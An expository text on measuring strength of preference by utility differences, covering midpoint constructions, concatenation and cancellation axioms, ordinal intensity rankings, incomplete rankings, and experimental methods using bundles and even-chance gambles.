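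To find the salary that gets 0.75, the proof starts at 74.6 and adds another improvement equal to the one from 40 to 56, which leads to 96, instead of bisecting the upper half. One more improvement of this size must end at 120 for the scale to be consistent, and crossover guarantees that it does. Two equal steps lead from 40 to 74.6, and two more of the same size lead upward from 74.6, so the two combined moves tie. The move from 74.6 to 120 also ties with the move from 40 to 74.6, because 74.6 is the midpoint. By the linking axiom, two improvements on 74.6 can tie only if the person is indifferent between the salaries they lead to, so the last step ends at 120.

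For the employee whose ranking follows D, the last step does not land on 1. Her midpoint between 0 and 1 is about 0.618, and her midpoint between 0 and 0.618 is about 0.338. Starting at 0.618, a step equal to the one from 0 to 0.338 takes her to about 0.841. The remaining improvement, from 0.841 to 1, measures only 0.293 under D, while a full step measures 0.338.

An analyst who asked her only for midpoints wouldn't notice the problem. She would name 0.338, 0.618 and 0.827, he would assign them utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the result would look like any other utility scale. He would discover the problem only by asking her to compare a quarter step from the lower half with one from the upper half. She would find the lower step bigger, at 0.338 against 0.316.

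The same question can reveal ordinary mistakes. Suppose the job seeker says that 80 is the midpoint, perhaps because it is the arithmetic mean of 40 and 120. If the later midpoints are accurate, the lower quarter steps are worth about 0.283 on the true scale and the upper ones about 0.217. But the analyst can't tell from a mismatch alone whether one answer was wrong or the person violates crossover. He can ask for the first midpoint again, and if the mismatch persists after careful answers, a violation of the axiom becomes the more likely explanation.

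After n rounds of bisection, the construction gives a grid of salaries whose steps are worth 1/2ⁿ each, so the salary p steps above 40, written aₚ, gets p/2ⁿ. Since (aₚ,aₚ₋₁) ties with (a_q,a_q₋₁), crossover gives (aₚ,a_q) ~* (aₚ₋₁,a_q₋₁). Moving both members of a pair down one step therefore leaves its rank unchanged, so any two pairs whose members are the same number of steps apart tie. By the linking axiom, pairs with more steps between their members rank higher. For salaries outside the original range, the proof adds whole units above 120 or below 40 for as long as there are salaries to match them.

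Grid points bound the values of other salaries. A salary of 60 lies between 56 and 74.6, so its value is between 0.25 and 0.5. The next two rounds assign 0.375 to a salary of 65.0 and 0.3125 to one of 60.4, which puts the value of 60 between 0.25 and 0.3125. Further rounds narrow the range to about 0.307.

The squeeze works only if the grid comes arbitrarily close to every salary, and continuity ensures this in two ways. First, it rules out an endless run of equal steps that stays below some salary. The steps in such a run would approach a limit, where a real improvement would rank no higher than no change. Second, continuity rules out a gap between 60 and the grid points below it. As the steps shrink, these points approach a limit, and getting 60 instead of that limit ties with no change, so by the linking axiom the person is indifferent between the two salaries.

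Suppes and Winet defended the assumption of midpoints on practical grounds. They pointed out that psychologists already asked subjects to choose a tone halfway between two others, and they thought a midpoint more reasonable to assume than a point one-seventh of the way along. Fishburn was more skeptical, writing that anyone who could name the exact sum midway between $0 and $100,000 has a judgment "rather more acute than that of most mortals." If the job seeker would accept anything from 70 to 80 as the midpoint, the procedure yields a range of possible scales, and the uncertainty in each midpoint carries over to later ones.

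### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The construction also shows that the scale is unique once its zero and unit are fixed. Suppose v is another function whose differences represent the job seeker's pair preference. Subtracting v(40) and dividing by v(120) − v(40) rescales v so that it assigns 0 to 40 and 1 to 120, as u does. Because the improvements from 40 to 74.6 and from 74.6 to 120 are equal, the rescaled v must assign 0.5 to 74.6. For the same reason, it must assign 0.25 to 56, 0.75 to 96, and the same value as u to every other point on the grid.

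Now take any other salary in the range. Both functions place it between the same two neighboring grid points, so after n rounds their values for it differ by at most 1/2ⁿ. This holds for every n, so the values are equal. Undoing the rescaling gives

v(x) = αu(x) + β,

where α = v(120) − v(40), which is positive, and β = v(40). The argument extends to salaries outside the range by adding whole units.

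This proof uses only the order of the salaries and the equality of steps, so it doesn't require v to be continuous. In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Hosoya (2023) proves more generally that if one continuous difference representation exists on a connected space, every other difference representation is a positive linear transformation of it, even without assuming that the others are continuous.

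### Ratios instead of differences

Uniqueness does not mean that differences are the only way to write the ranking. Give the five salaries the numbers r = 16ᵘ:

| Salary (thousands) | u | r |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 56 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 74.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 96 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 120 | 1 | 16 |

Each step adds 0.25 to u and doubles r. The two columns order pairs the same way, since u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w) holds exactly when r(x)/r(y) ≥ r(z)/r(w). Taking logarithms turns the ratios back into differences. Placing pairs end to end adds the differences in u and multiplies the ratios in r, and both satisfy crossover and concatenation. So the axioms don't show that people subtract, because a person who judged every raise by how many times better the new salary seemed could also satisfy them.

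The proof of uniqueness covers only functions whose differences represent the ranking. It doesn't cover r, which increases by 8 for the raise from 96 to 120 and by 1 for the raise from 40 to 56, though the job seeker considers the two raises equal. If the ratios of r are to keep representing the ranking, we can change r only by multiplying it by a positive constant, raising it to a positive power, or both.

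Baccelli and Mongin make a similar point about expected utility, the average utility of a gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The utility of the outcomes is unique up to its zero and unit only if we insist on ranking gambles by this average, because the exponential of the average ranks them in the same order. Baccelli and Mongin call such a utility "relatively cardinal", meaning cardinal for a given form of representation. A utility derived from pair preference is also relatively cardinal.

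The choice of form affects familiar claims about marginal utility. On u, each extra thousand of salary adds less than the one before, while on r it adds more. The job seeker's judgments are the same in both cases. Starting from 40 thousand, she considers successive raises of about 16, 18.7, 21.3 and 24 thousand to be equal improvements. She needs larger and larger raises whichever form is used, but calling this "diminishing marginal utility" presupposes the difference form.

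Treating a judgment about ratios as evidence about midpoints is also risky. In 1962 Galanter asked people what gift of money would make them twice as happy as a gift of $10, and the median answer in one sample was $45. If u($0) is 0 and u($45) is twice u($10), then $10 is the midpoint in utility between $0 and $45. Fishburn asks whether this reading is reasonable. One problem is that pair preference provides no natural zero. If someone includes the happiness she would have without any gift, then doubling her total happiness takes more than a second improvement of the same size, and $10 lies below the midpoint. A direct question about equal improvements avoids this problem.

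### Is concatenation arbitrary?

In 1938, when many economists were reducing preference to a ranking of alternatives, Samuelson called concatenation an "arbitrary restriction" on preferences. Baccelli and Mongin divide the economists' position into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only rank alternatives, and choices reveal only this ranking. A person can accept the first claim and still think that preferences include rankings of pairs. Samuelson's objection applies even then, because the person still needs a reason why rankings of pairs should satisfy concatenation.

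Whether we add differences or multiply ratios is a matter of convention, but concatenation restricts the ranking itself. The employee's ranking violates it however we write the numbers, even though her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and agrees with her simple preferences. So Samuelson was right that the idea of ranking pairs doesn't by itself imply concatenation.

The comparison with length leads to the same conclusion. When we measure two rods separately, then lay them end to end and measure the whole, we find that their lengths add up to the total. A person can likewise judge two steps of an improvement separately and then judge the whole, but we have to observe that person's judgments to learn whether they agree in the same way.

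Pivato claims that concatenation implies preferences that are "not merely ordinal". Baccelli quotes this claim and refutes it by replying that the comparisons settled by a simple ranking already obey concatenation. The reply also shows that concatenation never conflicts with a simple ranking that a utility function can represent. Every such function gives one way to complete the comparisons, and its differences obey concatenation.

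But D completes them too. It agrees with every comparison that follows from the order of the numbers from 0 to 1 and still violates concatenation, so completeness alone does not answer Samuelson.

The evidence from simple rankings is also weaker than it looks. A simple ranking leaves successive improvements unranked, so it never makes two of them equal. Two pairs tie only if nothing of value changes in either, or if the person is indifferent between their first members and between their second members. Baccelli therefore treats the Archimedean condition as trivial in the proof, since there are no runs of equal improvements for it to rule out. Concatenation has more content because it also applies to unequal pairs, but a simple ranking leaves out the comparisons on which a person is most likely to violate it.

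A better defense of concatenation treats it as advice. Suppose the employee compares two changes in her contract, from 0 to 0.72 and from 0.5 to 1. The second change seems bigger to her as a whole. But when a colleague divides the changes at 0.36 and 0.75, each part of the first seems bigger than the corresponding part of the second. On the ordinary reading of a pair, she gets one share of the week instead of another and never passes through the share in between, so the division is only a way of describing the change. If she accepts that, she has reason to revise at least one of her judgments, though concatenation doesn't determine which.

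## Few alternatives and pairs that cannot be compared

On the doctor's numbers, getting Los Angeles (40) instead of Chicago (15) is worth 25. A city that improved on Ann Arbor (0) by the same amount would have a value of 25. Solvability requires such a city to be on her list, because 25 lies between 15 and 40, but there is none. The axiom fails because her list is too short, not because she has made an error.

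Equal spacing, as with the five salaries earlier, is the only way for a finite list to satisfy solvability. If the step between two neighbors, x and y, were bigger than the smallest step on the list, solvability would require an alternative that is better than the worse of the two by exactly the smallest step. That alternative would have to lie between x and y, which is impossible because they are neighbors. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, objects that equal spacing makes the theory trivial for short lists. The doctor's values are all multiples of 5, so 16 more cities would fill the gaps in her list. If Chicago's value were 10√2 (about 14.1) instead of 15, no finite number of extra cities would be enough.

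Economists usually assume continuity where psychologists assume solvability, and *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) treats both as ways of making the structure rich enough. With five cities, continuity holds trivially, because a sequence of cities can converge only by eventually staying at one of them. To make the structure rich enough, continuity needs the further assumption that the alternatives form a range without gaps.

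The Archimedean condition requires that no difference be infinitely small beside another. It concerns the person's priorities, but it can fail only if there are infinitely many alternatives. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, describes people who give one good absolute priority over another. Suppose a health agency ranks improvements by lives saved and uses money only to break ties. Each extra dollar is an equal improvement, so a difference representation must give every dollar the same positive value. Enough dollars would then be worth more than a life, which contradicts the agency's ranking.

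If the agency's programs save at most five lives and a whole number of dollars up to 1,000, the function 2,001 × lives + dollars represents the ranking, because two differences in dollars can never be more than 2,000 apart. For unlimited amounts, Pivato lets utility be a list of numbers and compares the lists the way a dictionary orders words. Pivato takes no position on whether anyone should have such priorities.

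### Comparisons as inequalities

When there are only a few alternatives, the analyst can look for the utilities directly, without assuming solvability. Ranking (x,y) strictly above (z,w) requires u(x) − u(y) > u(z) − u(w), and a tie requires the two differences to be equal. A difference representation exists if and only if some assignment of utilities satisfies all these inequalities and equations.

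The doctor's own values are one of many solutions. Her five cities have four steps between neighbors, and fixing the ratios of these steps would take three independent equations. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many such equations a finite list needs. Her ties supply only one, which says that the step from Boston to San Francisco equals the two steps from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles combined. Her other tie is the same equation with the step from Los Angeles to Boston added to both sides. If the other four values stay the same, Chicago's can be anything between 0 and 20 without changing the ranking of any pair.

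The system sometimes has no solution, and Fishburn uses a standard theorem about linear inequalities to identify these cases. There is no solution exactly when we can add up some of the inequalities, repeating some if necessary, so that the utilities cancel and leave 0 > 0.

In 1964 Dana Scott turned this into a condition on the comparisons themselves, called cancellation, which extends Fishburn's condition on three comparisons to any number. Suppose that, in a list of comparisons between pairs, the pairs on the left have the same first members as the pairs on the right, and the same second members, counting repetitions. Then the pairs on one side can't all rank at least as high as the pairs they are compared with if one of them ranks strictly higher. On a finite set, a complete ranking of pairs has a difference representation if and only if it satisfies reversal and cancellation.

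To see how cancellation can fail when more familiar axioms hold, consider a second doctor, Ann, who prefers San Francisco to Boston, Boston to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to Chicago. Her ranking of improvements, from biggest to smallest, is an example of Gerasimou's with cities in place of letters:

| Rank number | Improvement |
|---|---|
| 6 | San Francisco instead of Chicago |
| 5 | Boston instead of Chicago |
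| 4 | San Francisco instead of Los Angeles |
| 3 | Boston instead of Los Angeles |
| 2 | San Francisco instead of Boston |
| 1 | Los Angeles instead of Chicago |

She ranks the six losses in the opposite order, so reversal holds. The linking axiom also holds. For example, every city is a bigger improvement on Chicago than the cities below it are. Concatenation holds too. The only chains that might violate it are those from Los Angeles through Boston to San Francisco and from Chicago through Los Angeles to Boston. The first has the bigger lower step (3 against 1) and the second has the bigger upper step (3 against 2), so concatenation doesn't determine which whole should be bigger.

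Let p be the step from Boston to San Francisco, q the step from Los Angeles to Boston, and r the step from Chicago to Los Angeles. Ann ranks having San Francisco instead of Boston above having Los Angeles instead of Chicago, so p > r. She also ranks having Boston instead of Chicago above having San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, so q + r > p + q. Subtracting q from both sides gives r > p, which contradicts p > r, so no numbers can represent both rankings.

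To put this in Scott's form, we add the reversals of the two judgments:

| Higher pair | Lower pair |
|---|---|
| (San Francisco, Boston) | (Los Angeles, Chicago) |
| (Boston, Chicago) | (San Francisco, Los Angeles) |
| (Chicago, Los Angeles) | (Boston, San Francisco) |
| (Los Angeles, San Francisco) | (Chicago, Boston) |

In each column, every city appears once in first place and once in second place, so the differences add up to zero. Yet every pair on the left ranks higher. Baccelli points out that co-concatenation is the axiom that fails here.

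This conflict is easy to explain because Ann's two bigger improvements share the step from Los Angeles to Boston, and removing it reverses their order. Longer conflicts can be much harder to interpret. Scott and Suppes showed in 1958 that no finite list of simple axioms can replace cancellation for finite sets of every size. For any particular finite set, the number of comparisons that must be considered at once has a limit, which Gerasimou, citing later work by Fishburn, gives as one less than twice the number of alternatives. With five cities, an analyst may have to consider nine. Luce and Suppes complained that there seemed to be "no simple way of summarizing" what cancellation implies about choice.

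### Ranking improvements without adding them

Gerasimou's alternative is to drop cancellation and represent the pairs directly, by intensities like the employee's D. On a finite set, reversal and separability are not only sufficient for this, as mentioned earlier, but also necessary. A preference intensity function s has three properties:

- s(x,y) ≥ s(z,w) exactly when (x,y) ≽* (z,w).
- s(x,y) = −s(y,x).
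- If s(x,y) and s(y,z) are both at least zero, s(x,z) is at least as large as either.

The last property, which Gerasimou calls lateral consistency, follows from the linking axiom and its mirror image.

We can construct s without any measurement by using Ann's rank numbers, with a minus sign for losses and zero for no change. Gerasimou calls this version canonical. The sign of s shows which of two cities she prefers, and the numbers preserve every comparison she made between improvements.

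But the numbers don't add. Her steps from Los Angeles to Boston and from Boston to San Francisco have the numbers 3 and 2, while the whole improvement from Los Angeles to San Francisco has 4. The steps from Chicago to Boston have 1 and 3, while the whole improvement has 5. We therefore can't assign each city a utility and recover the numbers by subtraction. Ratios and differences between the numbers have no meaning either, because any increasing transformation that keeps the signs symmetric represents the same ranking. For example, an improvement numbered 6 isn't necessarily three times as big as one numbered 2.

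Sometimes transforming the numbers makes them add, as squaring did for the colleague whose feelings were square roots of utility differences. A difference representation exists exactly when some increasing transformation of s adds along every chain, and no such transformation exists for Ann.

Gerasimou counted how many rankings each set of axioms permits. The table gives the number of rankings of improvements without ties for one fixed order of the alternatives:

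| Alternatives | Reversal and separability | With concatenation added | With cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 768 | 326 | 114 |

With five alternatives, a difference representation exists for only 114 of the 768 rankings that satisfy reversal and separability, or about 15 percent. Gerasimou suggests that these counts partly vindicate Samuelson, who called concatenation arbitrary, because most internally consistent rankings don't fit the difference model. But the same counts apply to distances between marks on a ruler, and those distances do add. The counts show how much the difference model rules out, but we have to ask people for their rankings to learn whether they are among the 114 it permits.

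### Who should get the ticket?

Ordinal intensities might still be useful for dividing goods among people. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, whose latest version dates from July 2026, considers a planner who has to give each person one item. The planner knows how each person ranks the items and how each ranks the improvements between them, but has no utilities to add up. In one example, three football fans want tickets to three World Cup matches, and for illustration we also know what each ticket is worth to them:

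| Match | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| B | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| C | $800 | $20 | $50 |

Fan 3 should get match C, because any other allocation leaves room for a trade that benefits everyone involved. The other two fans both prefer A to B. The total dollar value is higher if Fan 1 gets A, because Fan 1 values A $500 more than B, while Fan 2 values it only $60 more. Gerasimou compares rank numbers instead. Getting A instead of B is the smallest of Fan 1's three improvements, since Fan 1 values B $700 more than C, but it is the middle one for Fan 2, so Fan 2 gets A.

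This requires the new assumption that if an improvement has a higher rank number for one person than for another, the first person wants it more. Gerasimou argues that everyone's scale has the same number of positions, and that if the rankings contain all the relevant information, a planner would need a reason to treat them unequally. The method also keeps rich fans from winning just because they can pay more.

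The assumption is awkward, though, because which fan we favor can depend on the value of match C, which neither of them will get. If Fan 1 valued C at $1,100 instead of $800, getting A instead of B would be the middle improvement for both fans. The reason to favor Fan 2 would then disappear, even though neither fan has changed their mind about A or B.

Gerasimou calls an allocation intensity-efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing and no exchange of this kind improves it. With three people and three items such an allocation always exists, but with four of each it may not. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora are competing for one post in each of the four cities. They all rank the cities as Ann does, and Ben also ranks the improvements as she does. Carl and Dora differ from them on two comparisons. They consider getting San Francisco instead of Los Angeles a bigger improvement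 than getting Boston instead of Chicago, and getting Los Angeles instead of Chicago a bigger improvement than getting San Francisco instead of Boston.

Suppose Ann and Ben start in San Francisco and Boston. Carl and Dora give a higher number than Ann and Ben do to having San Francisco instead of Los Angeles (5 against 4), so whichever of them has Los Angeles should exchange it for San Francisco. Ann and Ben now have Boston and Los Angeles. By the same rule, they should exchange Boston for San Francisco, then Los Angeles for Chicago, and then Chicago for Boston. After these four exchanges they have San Francisco and Boston again, but each has the other's original post. Four more exchanges return everyone to their original posts. An improving exchange also exists if Ann and Ben start with any other two cities, so no allocation is intensity-efficient.

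None of the four rankings in this example has a difference representation. Such failures are rare when rankings are random, occurring about twice in a million simulated cases with four people and about 184 times with five. In the other cases, the criterion narrowed the Pareto-efficient allocations from an average of 5.5 to 1.8 with four people and from 12.2 to 2.4 with five.

The planner also needs only eight questions to rank all ten improvements for someone whose ranking of five items is already known. In each question, the person picks only the biggest of the improvements that could come next. But people may not answer honestly. Gerasimou proposes a procedure in which people first choose in random order and exchanges are then made based on their intensities. Gerasimou shows that a person can sometimes get a better item by exaggerating how much they want it.

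### When two functions disagree

The results so far assume that any two pairs can be compared. Pivato drops this assumption and keeps transitivity, reversal, concatenation and co-concatenation. A family of utility functions then replaces the single utility function, and (x,y) ≽* (z,w) holds exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w) for every u in the family. Two pairs are unranked if the first has the larger utility difference under one function in the family and the smaller under another.

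Suppose the first doctor has offers only from San Francisco, Boston, Chicago and Ann Arbor, and doesn't know how to weigh her research against being near her family. Her two functions, u and v, both assign 100 to San Francisco, 15 to Chicago and 0 to Ann Arbor, but u assigns 60 to Boston and v assigns 55.

| Improvement | On u | On v |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco instead of Ann Arbor | 100 | 100 |
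| San Francisco instead of Chicago | 85 | 85 |
| Boston instead of Ann Arbor | 60 | 55 |
| Boston instead of Chicago | 45 | 40 |
| San Francisco instead of Boston | 40 | 45 |
| Chicago instead of Ann Arbor | 15 | 15 |

Her ranking of the cities settles nine of the 15 comparisons between these improvements. The two functions agree on five of the other six, but disagree on whether Boston is a bigger improvement on Chicago than San Francisco is on Boston.

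An unranked comparison is different from a tie. If a slightly better apartment raised San Francisco's value to 101 on both functions, getting San Francisco instead of Boston would be worth 41 on one function and 46 on the other, while getting Boston instead of Chicago would be worth 45 and 40. The doctor still couldn't rank the two improvements, but if they had been tied before, the better apartment would have broken the tie. Averaging the functions doesn't solve the problem, because with the original apartment it values Boston at 57.5 and both improvements at 42.5, which is a tie that the doctor never asserted.

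By Pivato's theorem, a ranking comes from a family if and only if we can embed it in a larger ranking that satisfies the axioms above, a strong form of solvability, and divisibility. Strong solvability means that for any improvement and any starting point, some alternative provides an equal improvement on that starting point. Divisibility means that if a run of equal steps is an improvement as a whole, each step is an improvement.

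In the doctor's case we can describe each city by its two values, so Boston becomes (60, 55), and add imaginary cities for every other pair of numbers. One improvement ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as large in both numbers. Any change can start from any city, so strong solvability holds. If several equal steps add up to a gain in both numbers, each step is also a gain in both, so divisibility holds too. Solvability is easier to accept here because it applies to the imaginary cities, however short the doctor's actual list is.

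A family can also describe measurement error. If each of the doctor's original values might be off by up to 1 point, the family contains every function within 1 point of those values. Los Angeles instead of Chicago (25) still ranks above Boston instead of Los Angeles (20), because the errors can change the 5-point gap between them by at most 4 points. If the values might be off by up to 2 points, the ranking can differ from one function in the family to another.

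### Is an unranked pair a mistake?

Whether the doctor is making a mistake depends partly on why she can't answer, and Pivato distinguishes two explanations. On the epistemic account, a complete ranking exists but she doesn't know all of it. Perhaps she would value Boston at 60 if she knew how often she would visit her family. Completeness then describes what she would think with that information. On the metaphysical account, some comparisons have no answer. If nothing determines how to weigh research against family, choosing u over v would give her a single scale but would not correct an error.

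On the epistemic account, some gaps are mistakes, because the person's other judgments already determine the missing comparison. Suppose a worker considers two successive raises equal to each other and two successive increases in vacation equal to each other. She judges the two raises together to be a bigger improvement than the two increases together, but says she can't compare one raise with one increase. Her judgments satisfy reversal, concatenation and co-concatenation. But if one increase were bigger than one raise, then by concatenation two increases would be bigger than two raises, contrary to her judgment. So every complete ranking that agrees with her judgments and satisfies the axioms puts one raise at least as high as one increase. If her true ranking is complete, she should accept this comparison.

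The doctor's gap is different. Both u and v are consistent with all her other judgments, so no one can fill the gap by reasoning from them.

Pivato also proves that with 24 or more alternatives, an incomplete ranking can satisfy all of these axioms even though every complete ranking that preserves all its strict comparisons violates at least one of them. On the epistemic account, such a ranking must contain an error despite satisfying the axioms. On the metaphysical account, it might be correct, and if we had good reason to trust it, it would be evidence that some comparisons have no answer.

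The practical case for completeness is also weaker for pairs than for single alternatives. The doctor has to choose a city, and a ranking of cities is enough for that. She can accept the post in San Francisco without deciding whether it improves on Boston by more than Boston improves on Chicago. But she then has no single utility scale, so she cannot make claims about the size of a difference when her utility functions give different values for it.

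Experiments usually require subjects to answer every question, which can hide gaps like hers. Pivato notes that the resulting choices often violate transitivity, and suggests that the violations occur in hard cases, where subjects face uncertainty, complexity or many attributes. The choices in easy cases might then form an incomplete but transitive ranking. An experimenter could test this by letting subjects answer "I can't say" and checking whether their remaining judgments satisfy the axioms.

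## Turning a comparison of pairs into a choice

Someone who answers "I can't say" may mean that the question makes no sense. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if he were asked to compare his strength of preference for two improvements, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." Smith and Dyer quote the remark to illustrate the common objection that judgments about pairs don't correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical. Anyone can watch the doctor choose San Francisco over Boston, but nobody can offer her the difference between San Francisco and Boston as one option and the difference between Chicago and Ann Arbor as the other.

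The objection is nearly as old as the theory. In a 1935 comment on Lange, R. G. D. Allen wrote that a ranking of improvements "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice", and that only introspection or questioning could support it. Suppes disagreed. He had defended introspection, but according to Baccelli and Mongin he thought that choices provided more secure measurement, so he looked for choices that would reveal how people rank pairs.

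Most replies to the objection turn the comparison of differences into a comparison of sums, as Suppes and Winet did:

u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w) exactly when u(x) + u(w) ≥ u(z) + u(y).

People can't choose a difference in value, but they might be able to choose an option whose value is a sum. The doctor's comparison, 100 − 60 ≥ 15 − 0, can be rearranged as 100 + 0 ≥ 15 + 60. If one option is worth San Francisco and Ann Arbor combined, and another is worth Chicago and Boston combined, her choice between them shows which improvement she finds bigger. Such an option might be two items owned together or an even chance of getting either one. Payments and tradeoffs instead measure each improvement against a sacrifice.

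| Reading | (x,y) ranks at least as high as (z,w) if the person | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Items owned together | would rather own x and w than z and y | Neither item changes what the other is worth |
| Even-chance gamble | would rather have an even chance of x or w than of z or y | Attitudes to risk don't change the ranking |
| Payment | would pay at least as much for x instead of y as for z instead of w | Giving up money costs the same whichever alternative she gets |
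| Tradeoff | would accept some sacrifice on another attribute for x instead of y, but would gain nothing by accepting it for z instead of w | The sacrifice costs the same in both comparisons |

### Two items owned together

Suppes and Winet imagined an experiment with six household appliances of about the same price: a mixer, a toaster, a broiler, a blender, a waffle iron and a waxer. The subject is a housewife who owns none of them. An experimenter gives her two at random, say the toaster and the waxer, and lets her exchange either the toaster for the waffle iron or the waxer for the blender. If she gives up the toaster, she ranks the pair (waffle iron, toaster) at least as high as the pair (blender, waxer). With enough offers of this kind, the experimenter can compare every pair with every other.

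Their colleague Donald Davidson pointed out that she is choosing between two collections, the waffle iron with the waxer or the toaster with the blender. Her choice reveals a ranking of differences only if the value of each collection is the sum of the values of its items. Suppose she has the toaster and the mixer, and can exchange the toaster for the waffle iron or the mixer for the waxer. She may choose the waffle iron because the mixer is good for making waffle batter, even if she would otherwise find the waxer a bigger improvement on the mixer than the waffle iron is on the toaster.

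Midpoints cause a further problem. To find out whether the blender is halfway in value between the toaster and the waffle iron, the experimenter has to compare (waffle iron, blender) with (blender, toaster). The housewife starts with a blender and a toaster and ends up with either a waffle iron and a toaster or two blenders. A second blender is nearly useless to her, however much she likes the first. Baccelli showed that a simple ranking never settles which of two successive improvements is bigger, so this reading has trouble with the very comparisons that need more evidence.

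If both exchanges would leave her worse off, she will refuse them unless the experimenter makes her choose. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this disqualifies the answer, because laboratory experiments often put people in artificial situations. They add that an experimenter can avoid forced exchanges by asking only about improvements and inferring the ranking of losses from reversal. Davidson's point makes this inference easy to justify. If she starts with y and w, she can end with x and w or with z and y. In the reversed question, she starts with x and z and can end with the same two collections. Reversal and crossover therefore hold automatically if she cares only about what she ends up owning.

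### Why the linking axiom is not enough

Suppose a music lover rates single stereo speakers by their quality, from 0 for a broken one to 10 for the best, and values two speakers of quality x and y at

W(x,y) = max(x,y) + 2·min(x,y).

The worse speaker counts double because it spoils the sound of the other. We can also write W as x + y + min(x,y), a sum with a bonus that depends on both speakers.

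The linking axiom holds here. If he has two speakers of quality z and may replace one, he prefers x to y as the replacement exactly when x is the better speaker. But three of his choices don't fit together:

| He has | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4 for 1, leaving (0,4), worth 4 | 2 for 0, leaving (1,2), worth 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 10 for 4, leaving (1,10), worth 12 | 4 for 1, leaving (4,4), worth 12 |
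| 4 and 0 | 10 for 4, leaving (0,10), worth 10 | 2 for 0, leaving (4,2), worth 8 |

In the first row, getting 4 instead of 1 ties with getting 2 instead of 0. In the second, getting 10 instead of 4 ties with getting 4 instead of 1. By transitivity, getting 10 instead of 4 should tie with getting 2 instead of 0, but in the third row he prefers getting 10 instead of 4. His ranking of collections is complete and transitive, but the ranking of improvements that we tried to derive from it is intransitive.

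Rescaling the speakers' qualities can't solve the problem. Suppose some functions f and g, one for each place in the collection, gave sums that represent his ranking. The two ties would then require

f(0) + g(4) = f(1) + g(2) and f(1) + g(10) = f(4) + g(4).

Adding these equations and canceling f(1) and g(4) leaves f(0) + g(10) = f(4) + g(2). So (0,10) and (4,2) would have to tie, but he values them at 10 and 8.

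The condition that he violates is called the Thomsen condition. For all a, b and c in the first place and all p, q and r in the second,

if (a,q) ~ (b,r) and (b,p) ~ (c,q), then (a,p) ~ (c,r).

In the example, a, b and c are 0, 1 and 4, while p, q and r are 10, 4 and 2. Every sum satisfies the condition, by the cancellation just shown. For the converse, Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, uses a closely related condition with three ties as premises. A sum represents preferences over two amounts if they are continuous, satisfy this condition and are independent, meaning that the ranking of two amounts in one place doesn't depend on the amount in the other. The music lover's preferences are continuous and independent, so they must fail a condition of this kind.

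An experimenter could test the Thomsen condition with real appliances or speakers before drawing conclusions about differences. Suppes and Winet welcomed such tests and said experiments were planned. But ten years later, Luce and Suppes wrote that they knew of no experiment that had measured utility differences through exchanges or payments.

### An even-chance gamble

A gamble can also combine two alternatives. Suppose a person thinks event E has a probability of one half. She chooses between a gamble that gives her x if E happens and w if it doesn't, and one that gives her z if E happens and y if it doesn't. If she maximizes expected utility, she compares u(x) + u(w) with u(z) + u(y), so her choice reveals which of the differences u(x) − u(y) and u(z) − u(w) is bigger. She never gets both alternatives in a gamble, so it doesn't matter whether they go well together.

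The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched this method in 1926, and Davidson and Suppes turned it into a theorem in 1956. To find a suitable event E without assuming probabilities, they used a test of Ramsey's. If the person doesn't care whether she gets the better prize when E happens or when it doesn't, she must consider E as likely to happen as not.

Such an event was hard to find. Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran the experiment and reported it in 1957. Their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones, so the experimenters had a die made with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. They then measured utilities for gains and losses of a few cents. The results were inconclusive because the model's allowance for errors in the subjects' answers could also hide violations of expected utility.

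Midpoints are awkward here too, because the gamble that corresponds to two blenders yields a blender for certain, and a person who enjoys or dislikes gambling may treat certainty as special. Davidson and Suppes left sure outcomes out of their theory for this reason.

A more general problem is that attitudes to risk can change the answer. The doctor finds San Francisco a bigger improvement on Boston (40) than Chicago is on Ann Arbor (15). On this reading, she should prefer an even chance of San Francisco or Ann Arbor to an even chance of Chicago or Boston. But only the first gamble might send her to Ann Arbor, the worst city. If she evaluates gambles by the square roots of her values, the first has an expected utility of 5 and the second about 5.8, so she chooses the second. She still thinks San Francisco is the bigger improvement, but she doesn't want to risk Ann Arbor. Regret could also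 affect her choice, if she thinks about what the other gamble would have given her.

Luce and Raiffa pointed out in 1957 that axioms about gambles concern only choices among gambles, so a theorem derived from them can't establish that the resulting utility differences measure strength of preference. Paul Schoemaker, quoted by Gerasimou, calls such a utility a "compound mixture" of strength of preference and attitude to risk. To separate the two, we need an axiom that links the ranking of gambles to the ranking of pairs. For instance, we could require that whenever y is midway between x and z in pair preference, the person is indifferent between y and an even chance of x or z. On a continuous range, the two utility functions then have the same midpoints and can differ only in zero and unit. Bouyssou and Vansnick give necessary and sufficient conditions for this agreement in *‘Utilite cardinale’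 dans le certain et choix dans le risque*. The midpoint requirement is a substantive claim about the person, and the doctor in the square-root example violates it.

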